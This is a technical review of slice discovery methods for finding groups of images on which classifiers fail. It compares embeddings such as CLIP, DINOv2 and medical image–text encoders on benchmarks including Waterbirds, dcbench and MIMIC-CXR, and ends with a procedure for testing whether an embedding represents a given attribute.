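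The test also suits logits unusually well. Each setting usually accompanies a different class, so a bird on water gets a high score for "boat", and a bird among autumn leaves gets a high score for "land vehicle". The six logits are therefore almost enough to identify the setting. If two settings both usually accompanied boats, birds photographed in either would have similar logits, and CLIP might help more.

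On Waterbirds and CelebA, which have at most one error slice per class, FACTS and Domino tied, at 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. The Waterbirds test was probably too easy to separate them. In its standard test set, half of each kind of bird appears on the unusual background, so ten random images of one class would score about 0.5. FACTS is also meant only for correlation slices, because a heavy penalty doesn't push a network to distinguish a group that is rare in its training data.

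### Errors with a common cause in the training data

Wang and colleagues group errors by their cause in the training data. They give each image a vector, usually of 100 numbers. The dot product of a training image's vector and a test image's vector estimates how much the loss on the test image would change if the classifier were trained without that training image. They then cluster the test images' vectors with k-means.

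On part of SpotCheck, this raised the discovery rate to 0.91, compared with 0.85 for PlaneSpot and 0.64 for Domino, but the false discovery rate also rose to 0.15. Replacing k-means with two other clustering algorithms gave 0.92 and 0.89, so the result depended little on the algorithm. However, these vectors contain more information than activations, because they depend on each image's true label and can draw on earlier layers of the network.

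The method did better than Domino with CLIP on dcbench's photographs too:

| Precision-at-10 | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Influence vectors | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The gain was largest on rare slices, where we would expect it to be smallest because the classifier has had few examples to learn from. Perhaps the earlier layers retain details that the last one has lost, or perhaps k-means suits these slices better than Domino's mixture model. The baseline is also not very stable, since Domino scored 0.53 on rare slices when Yu and colleagues ran it. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a classifier contains no useful information about groups it has rarely seen.

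Some failures are almost impossible to explain from the test images alone. Wang and colleagues trained a network to estimate bone age from X-rays, after adding an artificial mark, such as a tag, to every training image from one age group. The network did badly on that age group in testing, but CLIP could not have revealed why, because none of the test images had the mark. The influence vectors isolated the failing group and also helped identify the cause, since about 80% of the training images that most harmed predictions for that group had the mark.

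In another case, the method put misclassified vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same slice. The most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which the network apparently confused with a thin snake. CLIP would be unlikely to place snakes near clocks. But without those training images, a reviewer might well have dismissed the slice as incoherent.

### Clustering predicted concepts

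Konforti and colleagues designed CB-SLICE for classifiers built on named concepts. It considers only images the classifier gets wrong. For each class, it keeps the ten concepts whose presence or absence would most change the predicted class. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the classifier's logits for those concepts, with extra terms that favour groups whose images share both their true concepts and their predicted concepts.

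The table gives the share of images that belong to the true slice, first among the top ten and then in the whole discovered slice. All three methods examined the same concept-based classifiers, which learned concepts and classes together.

| | Domino | GEORGE | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
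| MetaShift | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.86 |

Konforti and colleagues describe Domino as searching CLIP's space and GEORGE as clustering the classifier's own embeddings, and presumably ran them that way. If so, CB-SLICE and GEORGE both used information from the classifier, yet they came first and last on two of the three datasets. Using the classifier's own representation therefore doesn't guarantee good results.

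Much of CB-SLICE's advantage may come from discarding correctly classified images. On Waterbirds, the classifier's accuracies imply about 30 errors on landbirds over water and 8 on landbirds over land, so 79% of misclassified landbirds belong to the true slice. For waterbirds, the figure is 28%. Listing the errors for each class, without any embedding, would therefore average 0.53 on the whole-slice measure, more than twice Domino's score. The same calculation for MetaShift gives 0.72, equal to GEORGE's score. CB-SLICE improves on these error lists on both datasets, but by much less than it improves on Domino. It also divided the Waterbirds errors into ten groups, while the other two methods divided all the images into four, and smaller groups are more likely to be pure.

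The concept labels give CB-SLICE another advantage. On Waterbirds, the classifier learned 112 concepts about the birds and four about the background, such as "lake" and "forest". On CelebA, the concepts included blond hair, which defines one of the slices. So someone had already named the attributes the method was supposed to discover. Without such labels, a developer has to create them. Konforti and colleagues used CLIP to do this for MetaShift, so although the representation that beat Domino there was the classifier's own, the classifier learned much of it from CLIP.

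Predicted concepts can also show whether a classifier failed to recognise an attribute or recognised it and still gave the wrong answer. In one test, a network had to add two handwritten digits, and pairs of twos were scarce in the training data. The network identified both twos correctly but gave the wrong sum. It had learned to recognise twos from other pairs, where they were common, but the combination was unfamiliar. A rare slice like this can be easy to find in the classifier's own representation. That may be another reason the influence vectors did so well on rare slices, although dcbench's rare slices are mostly unusual objects, not combinations.

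In some Waterbirds errors, by contrast, the network got the bird's size wrong. It labelled certain landbirds "medium size", a description that fits waterbirds in about 94% of cases. The background alone could not explain the failure, because the network still classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. Domino would have to describe the same slice using CLIP, which has no access to the size the network predicted.

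Developers can also combine the two kinds of representation. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, describes a method called LADDER that translates a classifier's activations into an image–text space. For each class, LADDER compares the average embedding of correctly classified images with that of misclassified ones, and retrieves sentences that match the difference. Images without the attributes in those sentences become candidate error slices. LADDER can therefore describe the classifier's own features in words, but it cannot recover details that the activations have lost.

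## Images and details that a general image–text model represents poorly

An outside encoder can supply an attribute that a classifier's activations have lost, but only if the encoder represents that attribute. CLIP learned from images and text on the web, so it may do badly on images that seldom appear there, such as X-rays, and on details that captions seldom mention, such as which way a dog is facing.

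### Encoders trained on X-rays and reports

Eyuboglu and colleagues expected ordinary CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they left it out of their medical experiments. Instead, they trained two image–text models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and the radiologists' reports on them. One model used ConVIRT, an earlier contrastive method for medical images. The other, MIMIC-CLIP, followed CLIP more closely, but its image encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, and its text encoder came from a network that extracts disease labels from radiology reports. The training set contained 89,651 image–report pairs from 70% of the patients, and none of these X-rays appeared in the slice discovery tests.

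ConVIRT was trained on far fewer image–text pairs than CLIP's 400 million, but they seem to have been enough. With simulated classifiers, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.765 with ConVIRT (95% confidence interval 0.747 to 0.784) and 0.695 with BiT (0.674 to 0.716), the best of the image-only embeddings.

This 7-point lead could have come from the training images rather than the reports, because ConVIRT had learned from X-rays and BiT from ordinary photographs. The experiment didn't include an image-only network trained on the same X-rays, which would have separated the two explanations. ConVIRT may also have had an advantage like the one BiT probably had on hay. Software extracted MIMIC-CXR's disease labels from the reports, so if the planted slices came from those labels, ConVIRT had already learned from text that named them.

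BiT's score on X-rays is surprisingly high for a network trained on photographs. It isn't comparable with the scores on photographs, because the X-ray settings contained a different mix of slices and the simulated classifiers there made fewer errors outside the slice. Still, it suggests that a general encoder can group X-rays usefully, so ordinary CLIP might have done better than Eyuboglu and colleagues expected.

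As with photographs, trained classifiers' own activations did worst on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive on correlation slices. Only 15 settings had rare slices and 30 had noisy-label slices, compared with 176 for correlation slices, so there is little evidence that a hospital needs an outside encoder for rare and noisy-label slices, where it should help most.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity from the scalp. They trained an encoder on 6,254 recordings paired with neurologists' reports, then used it to look for errors made by simulated seizure detectors. Precision-at-10 was 0.697 with this encoder and 0.532 with the activations of an ordinary seizure classifier. With only 30 settings, the confidence intervals just overlap (0.605 to 0.784 and 0.459 to 0.608). This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect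 of text than the X-ray one does, because both networks had learned from EEGs and seizure labels.

Eyuboglu and colleagues show three examples in which the planted slice consisted of young patients and Domino described it with report fragments that mentioned a young age. This fits their stated assumption that the paired text must mention attributes that might accompany the label, such as the patient's demographics. A hospital whose reports leave out age would have less reason to expect the same result.

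### Adding reports and metadata to the images

If the image encoder misses an attribute of an X-ray, the X-ray's report or metadata may still record it. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, tested this with BioMedCLIP, an image–text model trained on 15 million scientific pairs. They turned each X-ray's metadata into short phrases and encoded the image, the report and the phrases separately. They then joined the vectors end to end and ran Domino's mixture model on the result.

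They planted three failures in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR images:

- Correlation: in the training data for a pneumothorax classifier, supporting devices such as tubes had a correlation of 0.7 with the absence of the disease, the reverse of the usual pattern.
- Rare: only 2% of the positive training images for an enlarged-heart classifier showed the chest from the side.
- Noisy-label: in the training data for a classifier of abnormal findings, 30% of the positive images taken from the front or back had the wrong label.

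For each failure, they trained 100 classifiers on samples of 1,000 X-rays and searched 300 test images, 60 of which belonged to the slice. The table shows the average precision-at-10 for the best of up to five discovered slices. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute.

| Information in the embedding | Correlation | Rare | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
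| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Metadata helped most on the rare slice, where it directly recorded the direction of the view. A developer with that field could compare the classifier's accuracy on each view without slice discovery. Adding the report to the image raised the score by 7.5 points on the rare slice but made almost no difference on the correlation slice.

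The baseline is also too easy to beat, because it doesn't choose the best of five attempts. The best of five random sets of ten misclassified images would score about 0.65 for the correlation failure, 0.47 for the rare failure and 0.84 for the noisy-label failure. This comparison is rough, since Domino's slices can include correctly classified images, but by this standard only the rare failure shows a clear benefit from slice discovery.

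The noisy-label results were poor, and only three of the seven embeddings beat even the original baseline. With metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice, and the average score was close to the 0.35 expected from the best of five random sets of test images. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit attribute the poor results to the small number of positive images in the slice and the mixture model's preference for larger clusters. When they raised the slice's share of the test images from 20% to 30%, every embedding did better.

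They also looked for words that were more common in the reports or metadata of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. These words included "tube" and "line" for the correlation failure. For the noisy-label failure, the most distinctive was "portable", which is a useful clue only to someone who knows that portable machines usually take chest X-rays from the front.

The study used only one encoder, BioMedCLIP, so it can't show whether BioMedCLIP groups X-rays better than BiT or the classifier's own activations. Its results do suggest that BioMedCLIP's image vectors miss some of what the reports contain, since the report alone did slightly better than the image alone on two of the three failures and much better on the rare one.

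### Pairs of photographs that CLIP cannot tell apart

CLIP can also miss obvious details in ordinary photographs. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They wrote a question about each pair, such as whether the dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of these questions correctly.

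The differences fell into nine groups, including orientation, number, position, colour and camera angle. For each group, Tong and colleagues collected 15 pairs of images with a short description of each image, and tested whether a model could match both descriptions to the right images. OpenAI's larger CLIP models succeeded on about 20% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The low score is partly due to how the researchers chose the images. Most of the pairs come from a search for CLIP's mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how often CLIP makes them. The researchers also searched only for pairs that CLIP merges and DINOv2 separates, and the reverse search would have made DINOv2 look worse. But the pairs show a problem for slice discovery. If two photographs have nearly the same vector, no clustering algorithm can reliably separate them by the detail that differs.

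Newer encoders have fixed some of these problems. *Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares CLIP and SigLIP 2 with embeddings from large language models that accept images. The table shows five of the nine groups, with the paper's own model, AGFF-Embed, in the last column.

| Success rate (%) | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | AGFF-Embed |
|---|---|---|---|
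| Colour | 20.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Number | 20.0 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| Orientation | 0.0 | 13.3 | 60.0 |
| Position | 6.7 | 6.7 | 46.7 |
| Written text | 6.7 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of all nine groups | 20.0 | 35.6 | 61.5 |

SigLIP 2 did much better than CLIP on colour but no better on position. According to *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), one pair counts for 6.67 points within a group, so SigLIP 2's 6.7-point lead on number is a difference of one pair.

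The last column may not be directly comparable with the others. A score of 83.3% is impossible with 15 pairs that are each right or wrong, so Hu and colleagues must have counted differently for their own model. If they counted individual matches instead of pairs, guessing would score 50%, and 61.5% would be much less impressive.

Retraining CLIP has brought smaller gains. In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), Gong, Jiang and colleagues adjusted three versions of CLIP to make the similarities they compute between images more like DINOv2's. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four pairs out of 135. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports improvements on the same test for six versions of CLIP retrained with feedback from a network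 that reconstructs the images.

### Where the information about position goes

These matching tests also use the text encoder, so a failure does not prove that the image vector lacks the detail. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) examined the image side separately, using pairs of photographs that differed only in the position of an object, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. CLIP chose the right caption for 49% of single photographs but for both photographs in only 1.9% of pairs, so in about 94% of pairs it chose the same caption for both.

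LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives images through the same CLIP image encoder with its weights unchanged, got 93.2% of the pairs right, so the encoder does record position somewhere.

CLIP's encoder divides each image into small patches and computes a vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. CLIP uses only the summary vector to compare images with text, while LLaVA-1.5 receives the vectors of all 576 patches. When Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone, it got 8.7% of pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a similar version with all the patches. Slice discovery methods normally use the summary vector, so they would miss most of the information in the patch vectors.

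Li, Koh and Du retrained CLIP's final layers on the patch vectors, and accuracy on the left–right pairs rose to 9.7%, or 22.3% when they also gave the model each patch's location. Both figures are still below chance. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's training data, with captions that swapped "left" and "right" as wrong answers, didn't help.

A classifier's own activations can have the same weakness as CLIP. In SpotCheck, slices defined by whether a square was above the middle of the picture were hard to find using those activations.

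Relations between objects cause similar trouble. *GH-ESD* tested slice discovery on the errors of object detectors, with slices such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. An adapted version of FACTS had a precision-at-10 of 0.28, compared with 0.73 for GH-ESD's method, which uses a language model to propose descriptions of possible failures and a vision-language model to check them against each object.

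Some of that gap comes from the adaptation. The researchers marked a whole image as an error if the detector made a mistake on any object in it, so FACTS had to find the cause from image-level information. For one slice, faces partly hidden by objects, GH-ESD's precision also fell from 0.80 to 0.60 when it worked on whole images instead of single faces. On Waterbirds, where the slices depend on the background of the whole image, FACTS and GH-ESD both scored 1.0.

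CLIP also represents crowded pictures poorly. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more objects a COCO photograph contains, the less similar its CLIP vector is to the name of any one of them. With more than six to eight objects, the similarity was no higher than for images of random noise. A bicycle in the corner of a busy street may therefore have little effect on the photograph's vector, even if the bicycle causes the classifier's error.

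### Texture, style and fine categories

CLIP represents texture better than its trouble with other details might suggest. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) measured how much of each photograph's variation in brightness lay in each of 12 bands, from broad shapes to fine texture. They trained linear models to predict these amounts from frozen embeddings of 8,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested the models on 2,000 others. The correlation between predicted and true values averaged 0.52 and 0.56 for two versions of CLIP and 0.51 for DINOv2. It was higher in the middle layers of all three networks, at 0.71 to 0.76.

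A developer who suspects that blur or grain causes errors could therefore try vectors from a middle layer. But the success of a linear model doesn't guarantee that blurred photographs will form a cluster.

CLIP seems to give style less weight than subject. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found that it often put artworks with similar subjects close together although their styles differed. If a classifier fails on watercolours, for example, CLIP could place them among photographs of the same scenes and so hide the error slice. CLIP also has trouble telling similar shapes apart. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), searches for coloured shapes most often confused pentagons with hexagons.

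Developers can look for such differences in their own images. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* computes the similarity between every two images in each of two embeddings. If *K*<sub>D</sub> and *K*<sub>C</sub> are the resulting tables for DINOv2 and CLIP, and *n* is the number of images, the method takes

Λ = (*K*<sub>D</sub> − *K*<sub>C</sub>) / *n*

and finds the eigenvectors of Λ with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every image a weight, and the images with the largest weights form a group that DINOv2 holds together more tightly than CLIP does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other in DINOv2 and 0.3 in CLIP, and the two embeddings agree about everything else. The eigenvalue for that group is then about 100 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.05. Reversing the subtraction finds groups that CLIP holds together more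 tightly.

On photographs of dogs, the groups specific to DINOv2 mostly consisted of single breeds, while those specific to CLIP consisted of dogs in similar poses. DINOv2 may therefore be better for finding a classifier's failures on one breed, and CLIP may be better for finding failures on dogs lying down. The image–text encoder PE-Core also grouped dogs strongly by breed, so this difference is not a general result of training on text.

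The method needs no group labels, and it can show what changing the encoder might reveal. But it doesn't use the classifier's errors, so a developer still has to check whether the classifier does worse on any group the method finds.

### What captions leave out, and whom

People usually write captions to say what is interesting about a picture, so they are less likely to mention that it is slightly out of focus, that the camera was tilted, or that an object is on the left. They may leave out whatever they take for granted. A writer who thinks of light skin as the default might caption one photograph "a woman" and another "a black woman", and someone who finds their own kitchen ordinary may not describe it at all.

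An image encoder can learn an attribute that its training text omits, through other attributes that the text mentions. The X-ray model CXR-CLIP, for example, encodes patients' race to some extent, although radiologists have little reason to mention it in their reports.

When an embedding does not capture an attribute, slice discovery can miss a serious failure. For example, a classifier might be wrong on 50% of the images in a group that makes up 0.5% of the test set, and on 5% of the rest. If the encoder places the group together, that region of the embedding space has an error rate of 50%. If the encoder scatters the group evenly among the other images, the error rate is about 5.2% everywhere and no region stands out. The developer may then conclude that the classifier has no serious problem.

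This is most worrying when the classifier and the encoder have the same blind spot. In their survey of known failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues cite a study in which public object recognisers did worse on household items from non-Western countries and low-income communities. If such items are also scarce in CLIP's training data, or have uninformative captions there, CLIP may fail to group the images that the classifier gets wrong, even though the two models are independent.

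Eyuboglu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that embeddings trained on web data may reflect social biases, and they ask whether underrepresented groups are less likely to appear as error slices. They did not test this. Domino failed to find the minorities in FairFace, which is consistent with the concern, but the mixture model could have caused that failure even with a good embedding.

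Biases can also affect the descriptions. An encoder that associates "nurse" with women might describe a slice of women in uniform as nurses, leading the developer to look for the wrong images. Checking the description on new photographs would catch this mistake, but that check can't help with a group that never forms a slice, because the group has no description.

### Testing the embedding on a known attribute

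When a search finds no error slice, either there is none or the method couldn't find it. One way to judge this is to test whether the embedding represents an attribute similar to the ones that might matter. For example, a hospital worried about unrecorded medical devices could label a few hundred X-rays for chest drains and do the following:

1. Take images from a single class, with and without the attribute. Otherwise a model might predict drains simply by recognising pneumothorax.
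2. Split the images into two halves, with no patient in both.
3. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings of the first half to predict the attribute, and measure its AUC on the second half.
4. Repeat the test with a nearest-neighbour classifier.
5. Shuffle the labels in the first half and repeat both tests, to see what scores chance produces.

If neither classifier beats chance, the embedding probably doesn't represent the attribute in a form that slice discovery can use, so finding no slice is very weak evidence that none exists. If only the linear classifier beats chance, as with race in CXR-CLIP, clustering may miss the attribute, though a failure direction might still find it if there are enough errors. If both beat chance, finding no slice is stronger evidence that none exists.

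The samples must be large enough to tell these cases apart. With 100 test images, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it is only weak evidence that the classifier does better than guessing. The test images should also vary in other ways. If all the X-rays with drains came from one machine, both classifiers might recognise the machine rather than the drains.

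Predicting the attribute tests only the embedding. To test the whole method, the developer can simulate a failure, much as Eyuboglu and colleagues did with their simulated classifiers. The developer keeps the real images and labels but changes some of the classifier's predictions so that it appears to do worse on X-rays with drains, then runs slice discovery without the drain labels and checks whether it groups those X-rays together. Repeating this with smaller groups and fewer errors shows roughly how large a failure must be before the method can find it.

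Both tests require an attribute that someone has already named, whereas slice discovery is meant to find attributes that nobody has thought of. Success with drains is some evidence that the model represents other tubes and wires, but almost no evidence that it represents a faint change in the lung. A developer should therefore test several kinds of attribute, including at least one that captions or reports rarely mention.
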